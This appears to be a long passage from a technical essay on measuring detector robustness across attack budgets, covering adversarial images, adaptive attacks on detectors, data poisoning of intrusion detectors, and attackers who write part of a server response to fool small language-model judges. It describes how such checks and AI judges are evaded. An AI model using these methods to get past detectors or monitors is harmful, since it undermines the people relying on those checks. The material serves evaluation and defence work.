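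They also tested attackers who target both programs. For one pair of programs, the agreement score was 0.91 on unaltered images and at most 0.1 when the attack targeted only one program. It was 0.34 when the attack targeted both, and 0.52 when the attack also rewarded agreement between them. The detector's AUC was still 0.95 against that last attack, though they acknowledge the attack could be improved. One possible improvement is to do less damage, which might make it easier to keep the programs in agreement. The attack cut the programs' accuracy scores from 29.8 to 1.2 and from 19.8 to 2.7, far more than is needed to hide one pedestrian.

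*Optimal Zero-Shot Detector for Multi-Armed Attacks* (Granese, Romanelli and Piantanida, 2024) plots both kinds of curve for the same detector. The detector combines four small neural networks that read the outputs of a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The attacker makes four altered versions of each photograph, each by raising a different measure of the classifier's error. The test drops any version that fails to fool the classifier, and the detector gets credit only if it flags all the others. The limit on the attacker applies to the total change across the photograph's 3,072 colour values, each between 0 and 1, so even a limit of 40 allows an average change of only about 3/255 per value.

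| Permitted change | AUC, attack ignores the detector | AUC, attack also targets one network at a time | AUC, attack also targets all four networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.621 | 0.613 | 0.612 |
| 10 | 0.568 | 0.531 | 0.505 |
| 15 | 0.693 | 0.515 | 0.473 |
| 20 | 0.787 | 0.534 | 0.471 |
| 30 | 0.903 | 0.545 | 0.488 |
| 40 | 0.921 | 0.544 | 0.491 |

At a limit of 5 the three attacks do about equally well. At 40 the detector looks excellent against the first and no better than guessing against the third. To catch 95% of the attacks at that size, it would have to flag about a quarter of untouched photographs in the first case and 98% in the third. The last two columns also turn up slightly after their lowest points, so these attacks may not be the best available either. (Such small rises could also come from the changing set of images that fool the classifier.)

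Granese and colleagues point out that an attacker needs complete access to all four networks to fool the detector, and that the defender can always add another network. The first column may therefore be accurate for an uninformed attacker, but it can't support a claim about attackers in general. The gap between the columns shows how much of the detector's apparent strength depends on secrecy.

### An attack that leads to its own detection

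*Detection of Iterative Adversarial Attacks via Counter Attack* (Rottmann, Maag and colleagues, 2020) proves a theorem that seems to contradict the rule that more effort can't hurt the attacker. Under certain assumptions, the AUC of the paper's detector tends to 1 as the Carlini–Wagner attack runs for more iterations. This attack looks for the smallest change that gives an image a wrong label. The detector runs the same attack again on every image it receives and measures how far it has to move the image to change the label. A very short distance suggests that somebody has already attacked the image.

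The proof relies on the first attack ending near the boundary between two labels. A successful run converges to a point on that boundary because the attack keeps shrinking the change for as long as the label stays wrong. If the run stops within $\varepsilon$ of that point, the second attack, given small enough steps, stays within $3\varepsilon$ of it, so the distance the detector measures shrinks to zero with $\varepsilon$. Unaltered images almost always lie some way from the boundary, so the distances for attacked and unaltered images eventually separate completely. In tests on photographs with 1,000 iterations, AUC ranged from 0.89 to 0.997, depending on the data and on how each attack measured distance.

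Plotted against iterations, the detector's performance rises until it is perfect, because the extra iterations only make the change to the image smaller, which makes the attack easier to detect. An attacker able to run 1,000 iterations can instead stop as soon as the label is wrong, when the image may still lie well past the decision boundary.

The attacker may also deliberately push the image further past the boundary. Suppose the boundary is roughly flat and a typical photograph lies a distance $d$ in front of it. A change of $2d$ puts the altered image as far behind the boundary as the original was in front, so the detector's measurement no longer distinguishes the two. This change is twice as large as the one needed to reach the boundary. The Carlini–Wagner attack has a setting for this, the margin by which the wrong label has to win. Rottmann and colleagues set the margin to zero and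 left other values to future work, and they do not claim that the detector is impossible to bypass.

### Settings that suit only one budget

Even an attack aimed at detectors can produce a misleading curve if the tester keeps the attack's settings fixed. The image benchmark *RAID* uses ten PGD steps, each of which changes pixel values by a set amount on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows the average percentage drop in AUC for detectors the attack was not optimised against.

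| Step size | Limit 8/255 | Limit 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 64.8% | 69.8% |
| 0.03 | 57.6% | 78.7% |
| 0.05 | 40.1% | 73.2% |

A tester who chose 0.01 because it worked best at 8/255, and then kept it, would make the detectors look sturdier at 16/255 than they are. At still larger limits the error becomes absolute. Ten steps of 0.01 can't move a pixel by more than 0.1, which is 25.5/255, so past that limit the curve would be perfectly flat for any detector at all. Random noise, which lowered AUC far less than the tuned attack did, produces a shallow curve for a different reason, since it doesn't search for anything. (RAID alters genuine photographs as well as generated images, so its AUCs fall further than they would if only the attacker's items changed.)

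An adaptive attack also has a setting for how much weight it gives to fooling the detector. When Granese and colleagues targeted all four networks at a limit of 40, AUC was 0.49 with a weight of 0.1 and 0.73 with a weight of 10. Alone, the second figure would look like moderate robustness. The most effective weight also changes with the budget. In a group of attacks that limited the change to each colour value, a weight of 0.1 was more effective than a weight of 1 at a limit of 0.0625, with an AUC of 0.44 against 0.50. At a limit of 0.5, a weight of 1 was more effective, with an AUC of 0.55 against 0.62.

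If a defence is random, the attacker also has to choose how many random draws to average over. *DRIFT* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025) defends an image classifier by passing each image through one of four small filters, chosen at random. The paper reports that, against an attacker who doesn't know about the filters, the share of altered images the classifier still labels correctly falls gently from 76% to 59% as the limit on the alteration rises from 2/255 to 20/255. It describes these results as an upper bound on robustness. An attacker who knows about the filters can average the direction of the best change over several draws before each step, and more draws give a better estimate.

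| Limit | Unaware of the filters | 5 draws | 10 draws | 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 76.1% | 74.6% | 64.5% | 60.8% |
| 4/255 | 74.7% | 57.6% | 44.4% | 38.6% |
| 8/255 | 68.3% | 37.5% | 24.8% | 18.5% |

Accuracy was still falling at 20 draws, the most they tried, so even the last column gives only an upper bound on accuracy under attack. Yet their main comparison with other defences uses five draws, and they emphasise results from an attack that also replaces the filters' true gradients with a crude approximation. Testers use this approximation when they can't calculate a defence's gradients, but these filters' gradients can be calculated. At 4/255 the approximation weakened the attack, leaving accuracy at 64.2% instead of 56.7%. The lower figure should count, because an attacker can use the true gradients.

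### Checking a measured curve

Readers can catch many weak attacks from the published numbers alone, for example by checking the results when the attack budget is practically unlimited. An attacker who can change every pixel by any amount can replace the image with an untouched photograph of something else. The classifier will give it a different label and there will be nothing unusual to detect, so AUC should be no higher than about one half. In the test by Granese and colleagues, the attack that ignored the detector could change each colour value by up to half of the full range, yet AUC was 0.95. An attack that fails this badly with so much freedom can't show much about how robust the detector is at smaller limits.

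This check needs adjusting when the attack searches through candidates, because even an unlimited search fails if the attacker's source never produces an item that passes. The tester can instead plant a few items known to pass and see whether the search finds them, or lower the threshold until the attack ought to succeed.

An attacker with more knowledge should also do at least as well as one with less, but RAID contains an exception at a limit of 32/255. With full access to one detector, the attack reduced its AUC only to 0.07, while an attack optimised on six other detectors reduced it to 0.01. The full-access attack had even done better at the smaller limit of 8/255, where it reduced the AUC to 0.03. The differences are small and the detector failed in every case, but the same fault in a test of a stronger detector could easily look like robustness. Similarly, accuracy should be no higher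 under an attack than without one, but Guesmi and Shafique report 82.0% under their five-draw attack at 1/255 and 80.5% without an attack. The two figures may come from different samples of images, but the attack clearly had little effect at that limit.

To repair a curve that fails such checks, the tester can carry results forward. For each target, the tester keeps the best item that any attack has found at this budget or a smaller one:

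$$\hat{s}_i(B) = \max_{a,\; b \le B} s_{i,a}(b),$$

where $s_{i,a}(b)$ is the score that attack $a$ reached on target $i$ at budget $b$. The tester then works out AUC and false acceptance from these scores. If the attacker also has to fool a classifier, only items that do so are eligible. The 2026 benchmark *Adversarial Frontiers* calls such a combination a Pareto Ensemble Attack.

RAID shows why both parts of the maximum matter. The table gives the percentage by which three attacks, all made without access to that detector, lowered one detector's AUC. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and the Common Weakness Attack looks for changes that transfer between detectors.

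| Attack | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 75.3% | 86.5% | 88.9% |
| APGD | 75.8% | 87.0% | 89.7% |
| Common Weakness Attack | 90.6% | 87.5% | 70.9% |
| Best so far | 90.6% | 90.6% | 90.6% |

A tester who used only the Common Weakness Attack would report that the detector recovers as the attacker gains freedom. Combining the three attacks without carrying results forward would still show a slight recovery. The last row removes it by choosing the best average. Choosing the best attack for each image could lower AUC further, because different attacks may succeed on different images. If two attacks each get past a detector on half the targets, together they may succeed on anywhere from half to all of them, and the two averages aren't enough to tell which.

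Combining attacks leaves the budget unchanged only if the budget limits the size of the perturbation. If the budget is the number of candidates screened, four attacks that each screen 1,000 candidates use 4,000 in total, and their combined result belongs at N = 4,000 on the curve. If the detector's scores vary randomly, picking the best of many runs also favors items that scored well by chance, so the tester should score the chosen items again with fresh random draws.

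### What recent evaluations changed

Most of these checks are old. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini et al., 2019) already advised testers to design attacks for the specific defence, confirm that an unlimited attack succeeds, and combine attacks example by example instead of averaging them. Recent papers have added better ways to report the results but don't always use them.

One improvement is to count an attack as successful only if it both changes the classifier's label and gets past the detector at a realistic threshold. In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) built a detector that looks for abnormal jumps between a classifier's layers. Its AUC on CIFAR-10 was 0.9999 against AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that takes no account of the detector. They then measured how often attacks succeeded in this stricter sense on images the classifier had labelled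 correctly before the attack, with the threshold set to flag 5% of untouched images. This measure avoids the changing set of targets described earlier, because every one of those images counts at every budget.

| Attack at 8/255 | Share of images on which the attack failed |
|---|---|
| SimBA, 1,000 queries to the classifier only | 97.6% |
| Orthogonal-PGD, designed to evade detectors | 33.7% |
| PGD on the classifier and detector together | 20.7% to 23.4% |

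The range in the last row comes from three weights on the detector's score. The attack did best at the largest weight, so a larger one might do better. Combining all the attacks image by image would leave at most about 20.7%, and probably less. Yun and colleagues say that the attack puts the detector under substantial stress, and they leave stronger optimisation and repeated restarts to future work. When the detector was placed in front of a classifier trained on attacks, the same joint attack failed on more than 93% of images. The first system's weakness therefore doesn't show that the detector is useless, but the system's AUC of 0.9999 did not indicate that weakness.

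Anyone can now test a new detector without building an attack, because RAID publishes 216,000 altered images. RAID describes this test as necessary but not sufficient. For one detector based on DINOv2, a general-purpose image model, AUC fell gently from 0.85 on unaltered images to 0.76, 0.73 and 0.67 as the limit on pixel changes rose to 32/255. For another recent detector, OmniAID, it fell from 0.78 to 0.09.

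The DINOv2 detector may be more robust, or it may just be unlike the seven detectors against which RAID optimised its images. RAID's other results make the second explanation plausible. Changes optimised against a detector built on the image model CLIP usually fooled other CLIP-based detectors, but two detectors of an older design still had AUCs of at least 0.90. Only a direct attack on the DINOv2 detector would show which explanation is right.

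## What the shape shows that one score cannot

Testing a detector at only one attack budget leaves most of the curve unknown, even if the attack is strong. The table gives false acceptance rates for three hypothetical voice logins. A bank that tested them only against attackers who screen 100 strangers would find no difference between them.

| N | Levels off early | Rises gradually | Rises suddenly |
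|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 20% | 6% | 2% |
| 100 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 20% | 36% | 89% |
| 10,000 | 20% | 49% | over 99.9% |

At the login whose curve levels off, a fifth of the customers have voices that half of all strangers can match, and nobody can match the rest. At the login with the gradual curve, the chance that a stranger matches a customer's voice varies smoothly between customers, following a Beta distribution. At the login with the sudden curve, that chance is 0.22% for every customer.

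### Reading the curve

The starting level is the rate at N = 1 or, if the budget is an amount of change, the rate for unaltered items. Limiting attempts cannot bring false acceptance below this level. The login that levels off starts at 10%, and cutting attackers from 100 tries to ten still leaves false acceptance at 20%. If each customer's impostor scores follow a bell curve, bringing the vulnerable fifth down to a 0.22% risk means raising the threshold by 2.8 standard deviations for everyone, which would reject more genuine customers. The bank would do better to replace the detector, or to find the vulnerable customers and ask them for proof of identity besides their voice.

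A detector whose performance falls slowly can still be the worse choice if it performs badly from the start. In *CivicBench*, one video detector's false acceptance rate rose only from 82% to 90% as the permitted change went from zero to four gray levels. The rate for Tau-Anchor, the detector that *CivicBench* proposes, rose from 22% to 42% but was much lower at every level of permitted change.

The slope shows how much a limit on attempts reduces false acceptance. At the sudden login, cutting attackers from 100 candidates to 10 lowers false acceptance from 20% to 2%, but cutting them from 10,000 to 1,000 still leaves it at 89%. At the gradual login, every tenfold cut between 10,000 and 10 lowers it by 13 to 16 percentage points.

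The sudden login fails mostly between about 50 and 1,000 candidates, where false acceptance rises from 10% to 90%. (A curve of the share of attacks caught would drop suddenly here.) Limiting the number of candidates protects the login if the limit is well below 50, but does almost nothing if it is above 1,000. If attackers can screen candidates privately, the bank has to shift the rise to higher candidate counts. With bell-curve scores, raising the threshold by about 1.2 standard deviations shifts it to between 5,000 and 100,000 candidates. A higher threshold rejects more genuine users, which this curve doesn't show, so the bank also needs the curve drawn with the threshold reset at each N.

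A plateau means further search gains the attacker nothing, provided the attack used to measure the curve isn't just stuck. The bank can then stop worrying about longer searches and deal with the accounts that have already broken. If the curve plateaus because attack scores have a maximum, raising the threshold just above that maximum stops every attack.

When two detectors' curves cross, their ranking reverses. The curves for all three logins cross at N = 100. A bank that can limit attackers to ten tries should choose the login whose curve drops suddenly, while a bank whose attackers can screen a thousand strangers should choose the one whose curve levels off.

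### The argument against testing at one budget

The case for drawing the whole curve has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A detector's score at one budget does not determine its score at another.
2. Between budgets that attackers could plausibly have, the differences are large enough to change which detector or countermeasure is best.
3. The tester does not know which of those budgets attackers will have.
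4. Therefore, a score at one budget can lead the owner to the wrong choice.

Which of two classifiers is more robust can depend on the attacker's budget. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) gives an example. With a small budget, an attacker fools the first classifier on half of its inputs and the second on none. With twice that budget, the attacker still fools the first on half, but fools the second on all of them. The paper also proves that for any two lists of budgets with no budget in common, there are data and two classifiers such that one classifier is better at every budget on the first list and worse at every budget on the second.

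The spam experiment of Biggio and colleagues is early evidence on whether real detectors differ this much. They trained their eight filters on 10,000 emails and tested them on the next 10,000. Each filter has a list of weighted words. It adds up the weights of those that appear in a message, and a high total means spam. The simulated spammer knows all the weights. For each message, it goes through the words from the largest weight to the smallest, inserting those that suggest legitimate mail and disguising those that suggest spam, until it reaches the limit on changes.

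The spam filters scored almost the same on unaltered mail, but their performance fell at very different rates until all were useless after 30 to 50 changed words. The damage depends on how much of a filter's total comes from its few dozen most heavily weighted words, which the score on unaltered mail does not measure. Biggio and colleagues altered lists of words instead of actual emails, so their spammer did not have to keep the message readable.

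The curves cross in their experiment on network intrusions. The detector learns what normal traffic looks like from recorded packets and flags packets that differ from it. It describes each packet only by how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs. The attacker adds harmless packets to the recording that have the same byte counts as intrusions planned for later. Shuffling an intrusion's bytes is one way to make such a packet. The budget is the share of this training data that the attacker planted.

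Biggio and colleagues compared two settings of a parameter that controls how closely the detector fits individual training packets. The closer fit performed slightly better than the smoother one with no attack, but worse when planted packets made up only about 1% of the training data, or around 200 packets among 20,000 normal ones. The smoother fit's performance hardly changed until the share passed 30%, or about 8,600 packets. With the closer fit, the detector learns to accept a small region around every training packet, including the planted ones.

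The exact position of the crossing may be specific to this test. It used 205 intrusions, so 1% is roughly one planted packet per intrusion. More varied intrusions could well move the crossing.

Both experiments show that a detector's score without an attack is a poor guide to its performance under attack. They give weaker evidence that a single test under attack is inadequate. One logistic regression filter was best at every budget, so a single test at ten changed words would have identified it. A single test with 5% planted packets would also have picked the smoother intrusion detector. In the intrusion experiment, the curve also shows where the two detectors' performance crosses, so a designer who is confident that nobody can plant 1% of the training data can keep the slightly more accurate setting.

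*CivicBench* includes a recent version of the spam result. Three detectors based on CLIP, an image model, had AUCs between 0.77 and 0.78 on unaltered videos. Two of them use versions of CLIP trained to withstand altered images. The table shows the share of generated clips that pass as real, which is a lower bound for these two detectors.

| Permitted change, in gray levels | Ordinary CLIP | Trained on changes of up to 2 | Trained on changes of up to 4 |
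|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 62% | 61% |
| 1 | 100% | 76% | 66% |
| 2 | 100% | 84% | 71% |
| 4 | 100% | 87% | 76% |

*CivicBench* also tests an attacker who alters real clips so that the detector flags them as fake, which lowers genuine acceptance instead of raising false acceptance. Two detectors' curves cross here. At one gray level, the detector trained on changes of up to two gray levels flagged 26% of 69 attacked real clips, compared with 35% for MV-MobileNet, which reads the motion data in compressed video. At four gray levels, the first detector flagged 88% and MV-MobileNet 57%. The detectors were only three clips apart at two gray levels, so the curves could cross on either side of that budget. MV-MobileNet also accepts at least 95% of attacked fakes as real at one gray level, so it is a poor choice in any case.

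The evidence that testers don't know the attacker's budget is mostly indirect. Image researchers usually test at standard limits such as 8/255, and Risse and colleagues knew of no paper that gave reasons for choosing them. Of 22 papers on robustness from three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 gave results at only one limit. For a bank, the attacker's budget may depend on whether somebody has leaked its software, because an attacker with a copy could make thousands of tries in private instead of three against the live system.

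### Rankings that change with the budget

Researchers studying image classifiers had documented crossing curves by 2019. Dong and colleagues compared TRADES and PGD-AT, two methods that train a classifier on altered images. TRADES was more accurate when the attacker could change each pixel by 0.05 of the brightness range and less accurate at 0.15. At the standard limit of 8/255 (about 0.03), well below the crossing, TRADES led by 56.8% to 48.3% against one attack that alters the image in repeated steps. Dong and colleagues used the same number of steps for every size of change, and an attack set up this way may not be equally strong at each size.

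The change is much bigger when the budget is the number of steps. At 8/255, PGD-AT and ADP, a defence that combines several networks, both had an accuracy of 56.0% against a single-step attack, so a tester who ran only that attack would have rated them equal. Against an attack that takes many smaller steps, PGD-AT kept 48.3% and ADP only 12.2%.

Risse and colleagues found that rankings changed at or below the standard limit. The table shows the share of CIFAR-10 photographs that four small networks, each trained with a different method, got wrong under attack.

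| Largest change | Adversarial training | Robust loss | Wide margins plus adversarial training | Wide margins for two measures of size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 38% | 43% | 42% | 54% |
| 4/255 | 68% | 57% | 63% | 74% |
| 8/255 | 92% | 73% | 84% | 91% |

Adversarial training goes from best to worst. The differences are too large to be noise, except for the one-point gap between the last two places at 8/255.

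Tests at two budgets can sometimes show which of two networks is better at every budget in between, because errors never decrease as the attacker gains freedom. The robust-loss network makes fewer errors at 8/255 (73%) than the last network in the table does at 4/255 (74%). The robust-loss network's measured curve is therefore better at every size from 4/255 to 8/255.

Scionis and colleagues repeated this kind of comparison in 2026 with 30 defences, using AutoAttack at ten budgets. When the limit applied to the overall size of the change, 17 of the 20 classifiers for CIFAR-10 moved at least five places in the ranking across those budgets. When it applied to each pixel separately, all ten classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, moved at least two places. A ranking at one budget therefore depends partly on the budget chosen, though these counts don't measure how much the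 changes matter, since two classifiers a tenth of a point apart can also swap places.

### Cliffs and gradual failures

Fujiyama and Shamim classify curves by shape, which is unusual. They argue that a single failure rate can't distinguish a checker that gets worse gradually from one that collapses, and that the two need different defences. They tested their checkers, which are programs for confirming break-ins, at 13 attack budgets starting from zero, each a share of the server's response. The test used 147 cases that every checker had judged correctly before the attack.

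They first measure the rise, the difference between the highest and lowest rates of false acceptance. A curve is flat if its rise does not exceed

$$\max\left(0.05,\; 2\sqrt{\frac{\bar F(1-\bar F)}{n}},\; \frac{2}{n}\right),$$

where $\bar F$ is the average false acceptance rate and $n$ the number of cases. With 147 cases this is between 5 and 8 percentage points. For the other curves, they measure how much of the budget range it takes to go from 10% to 90% of the rise. If it takes a quarter of the range or less, the curve is a cliff, and otherwise it is gradual. They leave the shape unresolved if the whole transition falls into one wide gap between tested budgets.

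The breakpoint in the table is the smallest budget at which a curve has completed half of its rise. The area is the average height of the curve over the tested range.

| Checker | Shape | Rise | Breakpoint | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-matching rule | Cliff | 100% | 2% | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Cliff | 84% | 50% | 0.37 |
| Mistral 7B | Gradual | 68% | 50% | 0.33 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Gradual | 45% | 10% | 0.29 |
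| Phi-4 14B | Cliff | 54% | 50% | 0.20 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Cliff | 22% | 60% | 0.09 |
| Three other AI judges | Flat | Under 3% | None | Under 0.01 |

The median breakpoint of 50% for AI judges covers only the five that broke. Leaving out the three whose curves stayed flat makes the judges look weaker than they were in this test, but those curves may overstate how robust the three judges are. When Fujiyama and Shamim searched for a text suited to each case instead of using their fixed list, they fooled one of the three in 8 of 12 cases. All eight judges were small models with public weights, so the figures may not apply to the much stronger models available in late 2026.

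The text-matching rule's performance drops sharply after about six characters, too early for any limit on the attacker to help. Fujiyama and Shamim replaced the rule with a policy that relies on either evidence the attacker can't write, such as a signal sent to the tester's own server, or agreement between two separate checks. The attack success rate fell from 97% to zero, but the policy confirmed only 18% of 39 genuine findings, because each had triggered only one check. When undecided cases were sent to a person, the system missed no genuine findings, but people also had to review most of the attacked cases. The protection fails if the attacker owns the server under test, because the attacker then receives the information needed to fake the signal.

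A cliff at 50% leaves more room to set a limit on how much of a response outsiders can write. If a tester can guarantee that they write no more than a tenth, Llama 3.1 has not reached its cliff at that limit, but Gemma 2 has already completed half of its rise.

### A budget that nobody varied

*Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (Alimoğlu, 2026) studies how to check AI work done on somebody else's computers. Because a language model's answers vary, the checker repeats the work up to five times and measures the distance in meaning between the claimed answer and each repeat. It accepts the claim if the median distance is within a threshold.

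With a fixed threshold and five repeats, the checker accepted all 15 honest answers, but also 27 of 29 confident falsehoods about the question asked. One of these reversed the order of two battles in the American Civil War. The attacker had not yet searched, so the curve of its success rate starts near the maximum, and testing at this one search budget is enough to reject the threshold.

Alimoğlu then set a new threshold for each question, at the average distance between the repeats plus one standard deviation. These thresholds also accepted all 15 honest answers and let through ten of the 29 falsehoods (34%). A stronger attacker wrote four falsehoods per question, ran the work five times to estimate the checker's results, and submitted the falsehood closest to the results of those runs. It succeeded on four of 15 questions (27%). The two rates do not belong on one curve, because the attackers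 wrote their falsehoods differently and faced partly different questions.

"Budgets were fixed once and never swept," Alimoğlu writes, so the results don't show the rest of the curve. If each batch of four falsehoods had an independent 27% chance of success and the attacker always picked the best, the attacker would succeed about 95% of the time with ten batches. But the rate would stay at 27% if four of the 15 questions are easy and the other 11 impossible. Five questions provide some evidence for a plateau. Their repeats were almost identical, so the threshold was close to zero, and the attacker failed on all five. If no falsehood can pass on those questions, the success rate can't rise above 67%.

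Alimoğlu varied the number of repeats from one to five, which made almost no difference to the fixed threshold. This tests the effect of the defender's effort, so it can't replace a test that varies the attacker's effort.

### Reducing a curve to one number

The usual summary numbers all describe the distribution of break budgets. Let $b_i$ be the break budget of item $i$ and $S(B)$ the share of items still unbroken at budget $B$. The area under the curve up to a maximum budget is then an average:

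$$\int_0^{B_{\max}} S(B)\, dB = \text{mean of } \min(b_i, B_{\max}).$$

For a curve that starts at zero, Fujiyama and Shamim's breakpoint is the median break budget among the cases that broke, so it doesn't reflect how many didn't. Breakpoint and area under the false-acceptance curve rank Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 differently. Gemma 2 has the earlier breakpoint, but Llama 3.1 has the larger area.

The curves for Gemma and Llama must cross. When the attacker writes 10% of the response, Gemma wrongly confirms at least 22% of the cases, while Llama can wrongly confirm at most 9%, because its cliff comes later. At the largest budget, Gemma wrongly confirms 45% and Llama 84%. Fujiyama and Shamim also compare the judges by a plain average over the 12 nonzero budgets and list Gemma as the worst, probably because many of those budgets are below 10%, where Gemma is weaker.

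*CivicBench* estimates a break budget for each clip from a single attack at one gray level, as described earlier, and reports the median. The median is 0.08 gray levels for STREAM, a published detector, which is less than the smallest possible change to a pixel. It is 5.3 to 8.4 gray levels for detectors built on one especially robust version of CLIP. The estimates are fairly accurate for these robust detectors. Raising the attack from one gray level to four multiplied its effect on the score by 3.8 to 4.4, close to the factor of four expected if the effect were exactly proportional. The estimates predicted the share of clips broken at four gray levels to within 11 percentage points.

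The median break budget can stay nearly the same while the clips that break first become easier to attack. Tau-Anchor's training includes a term that pushes the fakes nearest the threshold further from it. The median break budget was 7.7 gray levels with this term and 7.6 without it, but the most fragile tenth of clips had broken by 3.0 gray levels with the term and by 1.9 without it. At a limit of four gray levels, the detector trained without the term let through an extra 9.3% of the attacked fakes.

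Scionis and colleagues measure the gap to the best known defence. For each image, they take the largest break budget that any classifier in their collection achieved. Their Defense Optimality Index is the ratio of two areas, which amounts to

$$\mathrm{DOI}(f) = \frac{\text{mean of } b_i(f)}{\text{mean of } \max_g b_i(g)},$$

where $f$ is the classifier under test and $g$ runs over the whole collection. Usually no classifier reaches 100%, because different classifiers do best on different images. A new defence that beats the old ones on some images lowers every other score, but it can't change their order, since they all share the same denominator.

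With the index, researchers don't have to choose a single budget, but they still have to choose how to measure the size of a change. On CIFAR-10, the classifier that ranks first when the limit applies to each pixel ranks 16th of 20 when the limit applies to the overall size of the change.

A single score also can't show where two classifiers' curves cross. At the standard limit on the overall size of changes, one CIFAR-10 classifier in the collection was right 70.3% of the time and another 58.9%. Their indices are 59.5% and 60.4%, so the second is slightly ahead on average, because it does better against larger changes.

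Suppose every account at one bank breaks at exactly 500 candidates, while at a second bank half the accounts break at 100 and half at 900. The average break budget is 500 at both, so the two areas are equal, and the curves cross at 500. An attacker who screens 200 candidates gets into no accounts at the first bank and half of them at the second. An attacker who screens 700 gets into every account at the first and still only half at the second.

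Equal areas mean equal risk only if attackers' budgets are spread evenly along the axis. If nine attackers in ten have 200 candidates and the tenth has 700, 10% of attacks succeed at the first bank and 50% at the second. The areas also stop being equal on a logarithmic axis, which compares the geometric mean of the candidates needed to succeed. That mean is 500 at the first bank and 300 at the second, so the first bank scores better. The choice of axis matters a great deal when searches vary by powers of ten, because on an ordinary axis up to 10,000 candidates, nine tenths of the range lies above 1,000.

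### When one score is enough

An owner who knows the attacker's budget needs only the score at that budget. For example, a bank that allows three tries and is sure that nobody can screen voices privately can use false acceptance at N = 3. If the owner knows only how common each budget is, the right single score is the average of false acceptance weighted by those frequencies, but calculating it requires the curve.

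A single score also ranks two classifiers correctly if one curve lies above the other everywhere. Scionis and colleagues use this to save work. They attacked a new classifier with 4,000 queries per image, and its curve was already below the one an established classifier had after 12,000. More queries could only lower the new curve further, so they could reject the new classifier after a third of the queries. This assumes that no attack outside their collection would lower the established classifier's curve enough to change the order.

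No single score can show that two detectors' curves don't cross, though a model of the scores sometimes makes this reasonable to assume. If attack scores and genuine scores follow bell curves of equal width, the detector with the larger separation between them is better at every N. Similarly, the near-proportional growth that *CivicBench* found allows one attack to stand in for several. Even then, the ranking applies only to the type of error that the tester measured. The flat-curved video detector that passes 82% of unaltered fakes is worse than Tau-Anchor against disguised fakes at every budget. But it wrongly flagged only 10% of attacked real clips at four gray levels, while Tau-Anchor flagged 21% of the same clips.

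The best practical reason for a standard budget is that it lets readers compare papers, such as two that both report accuracy at 8/255 under the same attack. Curves that cover different ranges or use different units may have no point in common. But a standard budget also gives developers a target. Risse and colleagues found that on two sets of simple images, a classifier's curve bent at about the size of change it had been trained to withstand. They suggest that training may have moved the decision boundary just past that size. If so, a test at the standard budget would make the classifier look more robust than a test slightly beyond it would.

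Measuring one score instead of a whole curve often saves little computation. A blind search through 1,000 candidates already contains the data for every smaller N, and the estimator of Chen and colleagues extracts it without further searching. For altered images, an attack that looks for the smallest successful change gives each image's break budget, and so the whole curve, in one run. Scionis and colleagues drew curves with 4,000 to 12,000 queries per image, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566 for a single point. A single score does save computation in guided searches through candidates, because the tester has to repeat the whole search for each budget on the curve.
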